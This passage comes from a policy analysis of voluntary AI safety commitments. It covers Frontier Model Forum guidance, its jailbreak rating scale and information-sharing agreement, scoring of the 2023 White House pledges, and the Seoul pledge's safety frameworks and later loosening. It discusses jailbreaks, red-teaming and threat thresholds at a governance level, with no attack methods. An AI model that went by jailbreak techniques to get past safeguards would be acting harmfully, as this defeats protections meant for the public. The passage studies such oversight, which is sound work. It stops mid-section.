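| Microsoft | February 2025 | A medium-skilled actor ("High") or a low-skilled one ("Critical") | Nothing specified |
| Meta | February 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research and tools |

The Forum presents the threshold as a pattern in frameworks that companies had already published, and the publication dates are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already used the "novice" wording when it came out on 15 April, four weeks before the brief.

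The companies' thresholds also differ more than the word "consensus" suggests. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant technical training and is therefore closer to Microsoft's medium-skilled actor than to its low-skilled one. A model that helped only people with a technical education could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Microsoft's "Critical" level. The companies also use different baselines, with OpenAI comparing a model to the internet resources of 2021 and Amazon to those available now. If internet resources improve, Amazon's test could become harder to trigger over time, while OpenAI's would not.

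The clearest evidence from after the brief comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, two days after the brief, which is too soon for the published text to have prompted it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic rewrote the policy much more thoroughly in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the rewritten policy still commits the company to a set level of protection at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that it wanted to track the relevant threat more closely. The Forum's consensus, however, was about help for non-experts rather than novel weapons.

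OpenAI also kept its own terms. Five weeks after the brief, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected its models to become capable of "novice uplift", a phrase that echoes its April framework rather than the Forum's "non-expert". In 2026 OpenAI was still sorting models into its own High and Critical levels when it assessed the risk of cyberattacks.

So the influence seems to run mainly from the companies to the Forum. But staff from several companies had been meeting in the working group before the brief came out, so one company's idea could have reached another's framework that way. OpenAI credited its April revision to its own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field, and some of those experts may have attended the Forum's meetings. The Forum's general guidance on what a framework should contain, published in November 2024, also came before all six versions in the table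 and could have shaped their structure. However, the Seoul pledge had already covered much of the same content, and the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the main components of frameworks as in line with that pledge.

A better test of the Forum's influence would be whether companies change the parts of their rules on which they disagreed. The Forum noted that no one had defined "significant" uplift and that a common definition might be useful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April revision, points out that OpenAI's threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or one that enables all of them. If the Forum proposed a figure and several members then adopted it, the case for its influence would be much stronger. The 2025 brief proposed none, so a member could agree with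 all of it without changing its own rules.

### A rating scale for jailbreaks

The same pattern appeared in 2026 with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported in early July that Anthropic had published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Four months later the Forum released its own scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and Ferreira (2026) covered it on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

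The two scales use nearly the same four factors. Anthropic scored how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Anthropic had drawn on feedback from industry partners and government for its draft.

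This guidance is more likely than the biosafety brief to change what other members do, because it is much more specific. If Google or OpenAI began rating jailbreaks on the Forum's scale and using the ratings to decide which to fix first, outsiders would have fairly good evidence that one company's practice had spread through the coalition. It is too early to look for this, because the Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

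### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as a new jailbreak or a way of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, such as a group that is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model, and the methods it uses
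- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, for example help with weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's capacity to act autonomously

As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI found a prompt that got past its biological safeguards, it could send the prompt to Google. Google could then test it on Gemini and learn of any weakness before an attacker used it, without either company having to publish the prompt.

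In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. It had also used the agreement to develop documents on emerging practices for model outputs, and datasets for testing how models handle biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or harmful ends.

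The practice documents are probably the most relevant product to the question of influence, because they cover what a model should and should not answer, and a company could copy that advice straight into its internal rules. But the update does not name any rule that a member changed, or give the number of items shared or weaknesses fixed as a result. There are good reasons to keep jailbreaks secret, but a count would reveal very little about them. For now, the only support for the claim that sharing has improved safety is the Forum's own statement.

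The Forum also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. If that happens, non-members could get one of the Forum's main practical benefits without meeting its admission criteria. This would be good for safety, since a jailbreak may work on models from several companies, but it would give non-members one less reason to change their rules to join.

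Information sharing is also a weaker obligation than incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that these are separate tools and that confusing them could produce a system too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves the present agreement without the oversight function. The Forum has no equivalent of INPO's inspections, so a member learns about another's problems mostly when that company chooses to share them. Meserole told Congress that companies also need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them exchange.

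Some of the Forum's guidance covers what companies should keep private. In March 2025 the Forum sorted the results of biosafety tests into information to publish, to share with trusted experts and to keep inside the company. A member could use these tiers to justify publishing either more or less than before.

### Does the Forum change practice or record it?

An obvious criticism of the Frontier Model Forum is that it writes down what its members already do and calls the result a standard. Its own descriptions partly support this. The Forum introduces its report on testing models for dangerous capabilities as "a snapshot of current practices". Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) "outlines current approaches", and its annual report describes a 2024 brief as a baseline account of how firms currently approach security.

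The Forum claims more than this. In its annual report, it says it "played a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks" and calls its technical reports the most comprehensive resource on putting those frameworks into practice. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had pioneered new risk management practices and standards.

The second claim is easier to accept than the first. Anthropic's policy took effect in September 2023, a month before the Forum announced its executive director, and OpenAI (2023) published its first framework that December. The Forum did not publish its brief on the components of a framework until November 2024. Its members did pioneer these documents, but judging by the dates, the Forum itself played a later role in comparing and refining them. By February 2026, all six members had published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. That is a real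 change since 2023, though the Seoul pledge and approaching legal deadlines could explain it without the Forum.

Recording existing practice can still be useful because the six frameworks use different terms and levels. A common description makes it easier to notice when one company's rule is weaker than the rest, and it gives a company writing its first framework a starting point. The risk is that the description is limited to what all six can already accept, as happened with the undefined word "significant".

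A written record can also help a voluntary practice become law. The Forum does not lobby, but between September 2024 and March 2026 it sent five public comments to US government bodies, including two on draft guidance and standards from NIST. Meserole also told Congress about a project at INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, to write a formal standard for managing frontier AI risks. A contract or statute can refer to a formal standard, much as Nevada's law referred to PCI DSS.

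## The 2023 White House commitments: how much of what was promised can be shown

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum that month. Nine more companies signed the commitments later. Researchers have since scored all 16 signatories against the text, so the pledge is a good case for seeing how well outsiders can tell whether companies kept their word.

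### What the companies promised

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits companies to:

1. test models with internal and external red teams (people who attack a model to find its faults), looking at risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias
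2. share information about risks with other companies and governments, and establish or join a forum that develops shared standards
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from outsiders and from their own staff
4. reward outsiders who find and report faults
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models
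7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The Forum fits the second commitment so closely that its founders may have planned the two together. If so, they were partly promising something they already intended to do.

Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models a new one must surpass. Read literally, the text would let a company release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best one, so it also covered firms far behind the frontier.

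The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whether a state or European law would count, or who decides when the commitments end. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the pledge "an important bridge to government action". The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the pledge might guide later regulation, but also that Congress might feel less need to hurry if companies behaved well on their own. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology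 or hold the companies accountable.

### From a promise to a score

The main attempt to check the pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the pledge's wording and scored 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as model cards, policies and blog posts. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), which is low for yes-or-no questions, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's ambiguous wording.

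The commitment on model weights shows how the method works. It became three indicators:

- Does the company keep its weights in a secure environment?
- Does it run a programme to detect insider threats?
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it?

Anthropic scored 2 out of 3 (66.7%) on this commitment, and those two points counted towards its total out of 30. It earned the first point by describing security controls for its model weights, including a rule that two people must be involved in access, and the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that an insider risk programme exists. It missed the third because the policy mentioned tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restrict access to weights. Meta scored zero because it had published an intention to adopt some of these safeguards but no evidence that it had done so.

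Some of these judgements are debatable. Google received the point for access because a document about its production services says, in general terms, that only necessary staff have access. Cohere had written something similar about its cloud infrastructure but received no point, because the scoring treated protecting infrastructure as different from protecting weights. One point changes a company's total by 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

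### The results

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
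|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default to the eight of 16 companies whose flagship products did not generate audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. Many of them followed an existing industry standard for labelling content, so companies did best where they already had a technical standard to follow.

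The study's two average scores for model weights also differ because of a default. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and the introduction lists Palantir among the 11. In the detailed scores, Palantir instead gets all three points by default because it does not appear to develop frontier models, and this raises the average to 22.9%. No company that did develop frontier models got full marks in either version.

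At least 36 of the 256 points that the study awarded were defaults of this kind. Removing them and the corresponding questions lowers the overall result from 53% to just under 50%. The study's scoring also gives public reporting more than three times the weight of fault reporting, and weighting all eight commitments equally gives 49%. Under each of these methods, outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

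Some of the gaps were important. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered every risk listed in the pledge. They were also the only two that could show they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

### What a score measures

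A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find sufficient public evidence, which doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights very well and still score zero, and it would have a decent reason for not publishing the details, since a full account of its defences could help an attacker. But each of the three weight-security indicators was met by at least one company that builds models, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

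Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got a point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single public event in 2023. Those points were generous, since the pledge was for a detailed programme of testing for all major releases.

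A company can also earn a point for something that works badly. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's internal testing in one week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Such evidence could not lower OpenAI's score because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks. They did this partly for fairness, since it lets each company control its score through what it publishes, but it also makes the study depend on companies' own accounts.

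Meta claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the study gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

The two checks differ on OpenAI's "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for reporting faults. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the scheme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for fault reporting, citing a 2023 document, and recorded that the scheme had expanded to include model issues. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was worded so loosely that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. He also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their schemes.

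The pledge lists self-replication as something to test for, but neither of the two checks found evidence that Microsoft or Meta tested for it. Meta told Transformer that it did assess its models' autonomous cyber capabilities, which it said could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

### Whether the pledge changed anything

Even a perfect measure of how the companies behaved at the end of 2024 would not show that the pledge caused that behavior. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, or any company that never signed. The difference-in-differences calculation used earlier for the invented coalition requires both sets of scores.

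Some of the credited work clearly did not result from the pledge. Meta received two points for a climate partnership and an education programme that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce received one for a child protection task force based on a 2019 document. The automated part of the search covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before anyone signed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that companies report what they did differently because of a pledge.

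A year after the pledge, MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories, and six replied. The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, reports that the magazine found more red-teaming and watermarking but could not tell what the commitments had changed. Companies had other reasons to do both, including customers who wanted reliable products.

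Bug bounties are probably the best candidate for a change in companies' internal rules that the commitments brought about. In 2023 Google extended its existing scheme to cover attacks on generative AI, which it announced in a post titled "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". Inflection, which had no such scheme before, started a closed pilot. Both steps match the fourth commitment, and the title of Google's post suggests a connection. The evidence is still weak, because a company that had already decided to extend its scheme would have good reason to present the decision as fulfilling its commitment.

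### Why Forum members scored highest

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. If membership caused this gap, it would be the best evidence so far that a coalition changes what companies do.

A small part of the gap comes from the scoring method. Companies received two of the 30 points because they were members, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Dropping those two indicators for all 16 companies reduces the gap to about 30 percentage points.

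Early signing explains less of the gap between the two rounds' average scores than it seems to. The first round's higher average comes entirely from the six Forum members, which all signed in July 2023. Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. The September group also had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cutoff, so lack of time is unlikely to be the main reason for its lower average.

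Company size doesn't explain the scores well either. Apple, one of the largest companies in the world, came last, while Anthropic, which is far smaller, came second. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce are all large and scored between 50% and 53%.

A habit of publishing is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the study awards points only for what companies have documented publicly. Forum members met 81% of the indicators for public reporting, compared with 54% for the rest. But IBM and Nvidia each met six of those seven indicators, as many as Google, and still finished more than 20 points behind it overall. A company that writes thorough model cards may publish much less about its security or red-teaming, so this comparison is inconclusive.

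The gap is most likely due largely to a selection effect, because the Forum's members are the companies the pledge was written for. The models named as the frontier in the July text all came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. A company that builds such models needs staff who test for biological and cyber risks, and the Forum admits only companies of this kind. Inflection fits this explanation imperfectly, since it was developing its own models and scored poorly outside the Forum, but a single company is weak evidence.

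The timing also makes it unlikely that membership had a large effect. Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only seven months at the cutoff, and the Forum had published its guidance on the components of a safety framework only in November 2024. The four founders did score higher than the two newcomers, 78.3% against 66.7%, but this could be because membership gradually improved companies' practices or because the companies most committed to safety founded the Forum. Scores for Amazon and Meta from just before they joined would have allowed a much better test.

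### Three recommendations, and later pledges

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. Their clearest example of a vague commitment is "protecting children", which could mean blocking sexual abuse images or supervising young children who use chatbots. Meta received the point for working with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

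The study also recommends that commitments suit each company's role. Asking Palantir to protect the weights of frontier models makes little sense if it doesn't develop any, and this mismatch led directly to the study's trouble with Palantir's score.

Finally, they want the public to be able to verify what companies have done. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing that lists its actions under each commitment. This recommendation seems the most valuable of the three, because even a precise promise can be impossible to check without such information. The reports would need to include the company's earlier practices, or they would lack a baseline, as the study does.

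A second White House pledge, made in 2024 against image-based sexual abuse, partly fits this advice. For example, it gives Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different kinds of platform. It predates the study, so the recommendations cannot have caused the improvement. The Seoul pledge of May 2024 also predates the study, but it called for companies to publish a safety framework, and outsiders can easily check whether one exists.

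### After the change of administration

The Biden administration followed the pledge with an executive order on AI, which Wang and colleagues class as a mandatory measure. President Trump later rescinded the order, ending the move from voluntary practice to federal duty. The commitments survived because they were separate promises by the companies, but the administration that negotiated them had left office without creating a mechanism to monitor compliance. The Trump administration brokered its own accord in 2026.

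In March 2025 Anthropic removed the 2023 White House commitments from its website, apparently without notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse stayed up. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

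By August 2025 the 2023 pledge was publicly listed again, as the fourth of eight voluntary commitments on Anthropic's transparency page. The page linked the company's practices on risk assessment, security and reporting to other pledges, such as those from Seoul and the G7, but linked none to the 2023 White House text. Wang and colleagues had praised an earlier version of Anthropic's tracking page as a model for other companies because it matched each commitment to specific actions. The restored entry confirmed that Anthropic still counted itself as a signatory, but the page no longer matched the 2023 commitments to specific actions.

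## The 2024 Seoul commitments: how a pledge was followed by written safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Anyone can check whether and when a company published a framework, so this pledge is a better test of influence than the White House commitments were.

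### The frameworks that came first

The idea of written safety frameworks predates the Seoul pledge. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced it in 2023, according to its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a framework, with the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

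Anthropic built its policy from if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called each set an AI Safety Level and defined levels 2 and 3 in detail. It left level 4 and above mostly undefined because safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away.

Anthropic later said it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt similar policies and governments might eventually draw on them for laws. It thinks this partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the other two may have taken the idea from METR, which offers to help any frontier developer write such a policy.

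Influence ran first from METR and a few companies to governments. The UK government described the approach in *Emerging Processes Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, and the Seoul pledge has the same basic structure. The pledge can't be the reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks, so any effect it had on whether companies adopted one has to show up among the other 17 signatories.

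### What the companies promised

The text of the pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered paragraphs. The central promises fit together as a procedure:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and give examples.
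3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below each threshold.
4. Continue only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard is good enough, do not develop or deploy the model at all.

Companies also had to assign staff and resources to this work and show in a published framework how they were doing it. The stopping rule in the fourth step was the main advance on the White House commitments, which covered testing models but not what companies should do if the results were bad. The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed nearly the whole White House list, from red-teaming to labels for AI-generated images.

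The pledge gives companies a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, though with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. It covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company some months behind could argue that it has no frontier model. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their compliance, so they need not involve any. A company may also change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons, a condition that became important once companies began to revise their frameworks.

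### Who published, and when

Only three of the first 16 companies had a detailed policy when they signed, according to METR's count in August 2024. METR's online index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed 12 frameworks by 14 March 2025, a month after the Paris summit.

| Signatory | Signed | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
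| Google | May 2024 | May 2024, before the pledge |
| Naver | May 2024 | Mid-2024 |
| Magic | Later | Mid-2024 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) |
| Cohere | May 2024 | Early 2025 |
| G42 | May 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Nvidia | Later | Early 2025 |
| IBM | May 2024 | None, but a summary of its existing AI governance |
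| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | None of this kind, but a framework for AI on devices |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | Later | None by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | Later | None by December 2025 |

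Most of the later frameworks appeared close to the deadline. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks and noted that over half had announced them in 2025. Since METR's index listed all 12 by mid-March, at least seven of the nine later frameworks must have appeared in about the first ten weeks of that year, with the Paris summit in the middle of that period.

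After that, new frameworks stopped appearing. METR listed the same six signatories without a framework in December 2025 as in March. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Z.ai or from Mistral, a French company that had missed a deadline set for a summit in France. So most companies that complied did so on time, and those that missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up.

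Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. When the UK government announced the pledge, it stressed that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the stopping rule. Of the five signatories from those two countries, only the Emirati firm G42 had published a framework by the end of 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including IBM, Samsung and all three Chinese companies.

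If companies would have published safety frameworks without the pledge, some that never signed should have published one too, but METR's index lists none that did. The closest case is Magic, a small American developer of coding models, which published its policy in mid-2024. The UK government added Magic and the other later signatories to its list only on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Magic may have agreed to sign well before that date, so this is weak evidence that it acted independently. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the best-known developers outside the pledge, signed a separate set of Chinese commitments and had published no framework by June 2026.

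This comparison has a selection effect, because a company that expects to publish a framework has less to lose by signing. Both of the well-known non-signatories are also Chinese, and Chinese companies that signed behaved no differently from those two. But the timing is hard to explain without the pledge, because companies' first frameworks came out around a date that mattered only because of it. If companies had mainly been preparing for the European Union's duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, the frameworks should have come out through that summer.

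So the pledge probably caused several companies to write and publish a framework when they did. It is less clear that it changed how they worked. A large firm such as Microsoft may already have been reviewing its models for similar risks, and then written the process down for the Paris summit.

### From a pause to "appropriate safeguards"

The promise to stop is the most demanding part of the pledge, and comparing its versions shows what later companies copied. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original 2023 version, and METR quotes the later ones.

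| Text | Trigger | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its models advance faster than its ability to comply with safety procedures | Temporarily pause training of more powerful models |
| Seoul pledge, 2024 | No safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold | Neither develop nor deploy the model |
| Meta, 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
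| Amazon, 2025 | The model crosses a critical capability threshold | Apply "appropriate safeguards" |

Meta and Amazon both kept the basic sequence, in which a company defines a dangerous ability, tests for it and responds if the model has it, but they weakened different parts. Meta's trigger depends on other companies' models because it applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If Meta and another firm each had a model that could help a small group make the same weapon, neither model would meet that condition, and Meta could continue. Meta's April 2026 version uses the word only for deployment. Amazon's trigger is easier to reach, but its response is vaguer. According to METR, Amazon sets a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development.

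METR checked all 12 frameworks for nine such elements in December 2025. Every framework had some form of deployment safeguards, some accountability measures and a process for updates. Three, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, lacked capability thresholds, though the pledge had explicitly called for thresholds. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had them for halting development.

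Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had all three elements, and three of these six had frameworks before the pledge. Of the 17 signatories that started without a framework, nine published one, and three of those nine included all of the pledge's central elements. This count is fairly generous, since METR recorded only whether an element was present, not how strong it was.

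### How good the frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks in much more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, and used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention it and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

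On outside audits, for example, G42 scored 90% for committing to an annual external audit of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75% because its reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Meta scored 10% for mentioning that it might involve outside experts.

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of seven experts give companies letter grades in six areas, based on public evidence and a company survey. One area is safety frameworks, for which the criteria come from SaferAI. The panel does its own grading, but it uses SaferAI's criteria, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

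| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not covered |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Amazon | 18% | Not covered |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not covered |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not covered |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Magic | 11% | Not covered |
| Naver | 10% | Not covered |
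| Cohere | 8% | Not covered |

The three companies that had frameworks before the pledge average 29% on SaferAI's scale, and the nine that adopted them later average 16%. G42 has the best score among the later nine, but SaferAI helped write its framework. The pledge seems to have led more companies to adopt frameworks, but mostly weaker ones.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability of an AI disaster reliably. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap between typical and best practice was widest for governance, which includes audits and who can overrule whom. Companies could adopt those practices from other industries without any new science.

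All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, usually because they relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. This is a serious weakness because the purpose of the pledge was to set thresholds. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that they had not already listed.

Publishing a framework also makes surprisingly little difference to the grades given by the Future of Life Institute's panel. Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, each got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published one, got a D.

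Both methods, like the study of the White House commitments, rely mainly on documents, and a company might not do what its documents say. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

Some evidence suggests that frameworks change what companies do. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop classifiers, separate systems that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. Without a threshold, OpenAI would have had no defined point at which to make such an announcement. However, both companies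 had frameworks before Seoul, so these cases provide little evidence of the pledge's effect.

### Companies revise their promises

Several companies have since loosened their frameworks. xAI's February 2025 draft committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to outside tests in the final version that August, and xAI wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. The draft also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and xAI dropped the thresholds a month later. A draft is not a final promise, but dropping thresholds after a model has exceeded them is worse than dropping them beforehand.

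The third version of Google DeepMind's framework was broader and vaguer than the second. It added a threshold for models that manipulate people. The company had earlier given twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, but the new version referred to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and began to allow decisions based on how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models.

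OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for minimising them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new structure more sensible but criticised OpenAI for not saying how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

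OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, because it no longer fit the company's definition of one. The blogger thezvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the framework's first version had set the critical threshold at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

There is a reasonable case for taking competitors into account. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a company that holds back a similar model prevents little additional harm and may lose customers to the less careful firm. But every company can reason this way. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, a second might lower its own to match, and a third might then compare itself with both. Each step adds only a little risk to what is already available, yet safeguards across the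 industry end up much weaker than they were. Anthropic's May 2025 policy contained a version of the clause that addresses part of this problem. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed the commitment to pause. It gave three reasons, which it considered a problem mainly in combination:

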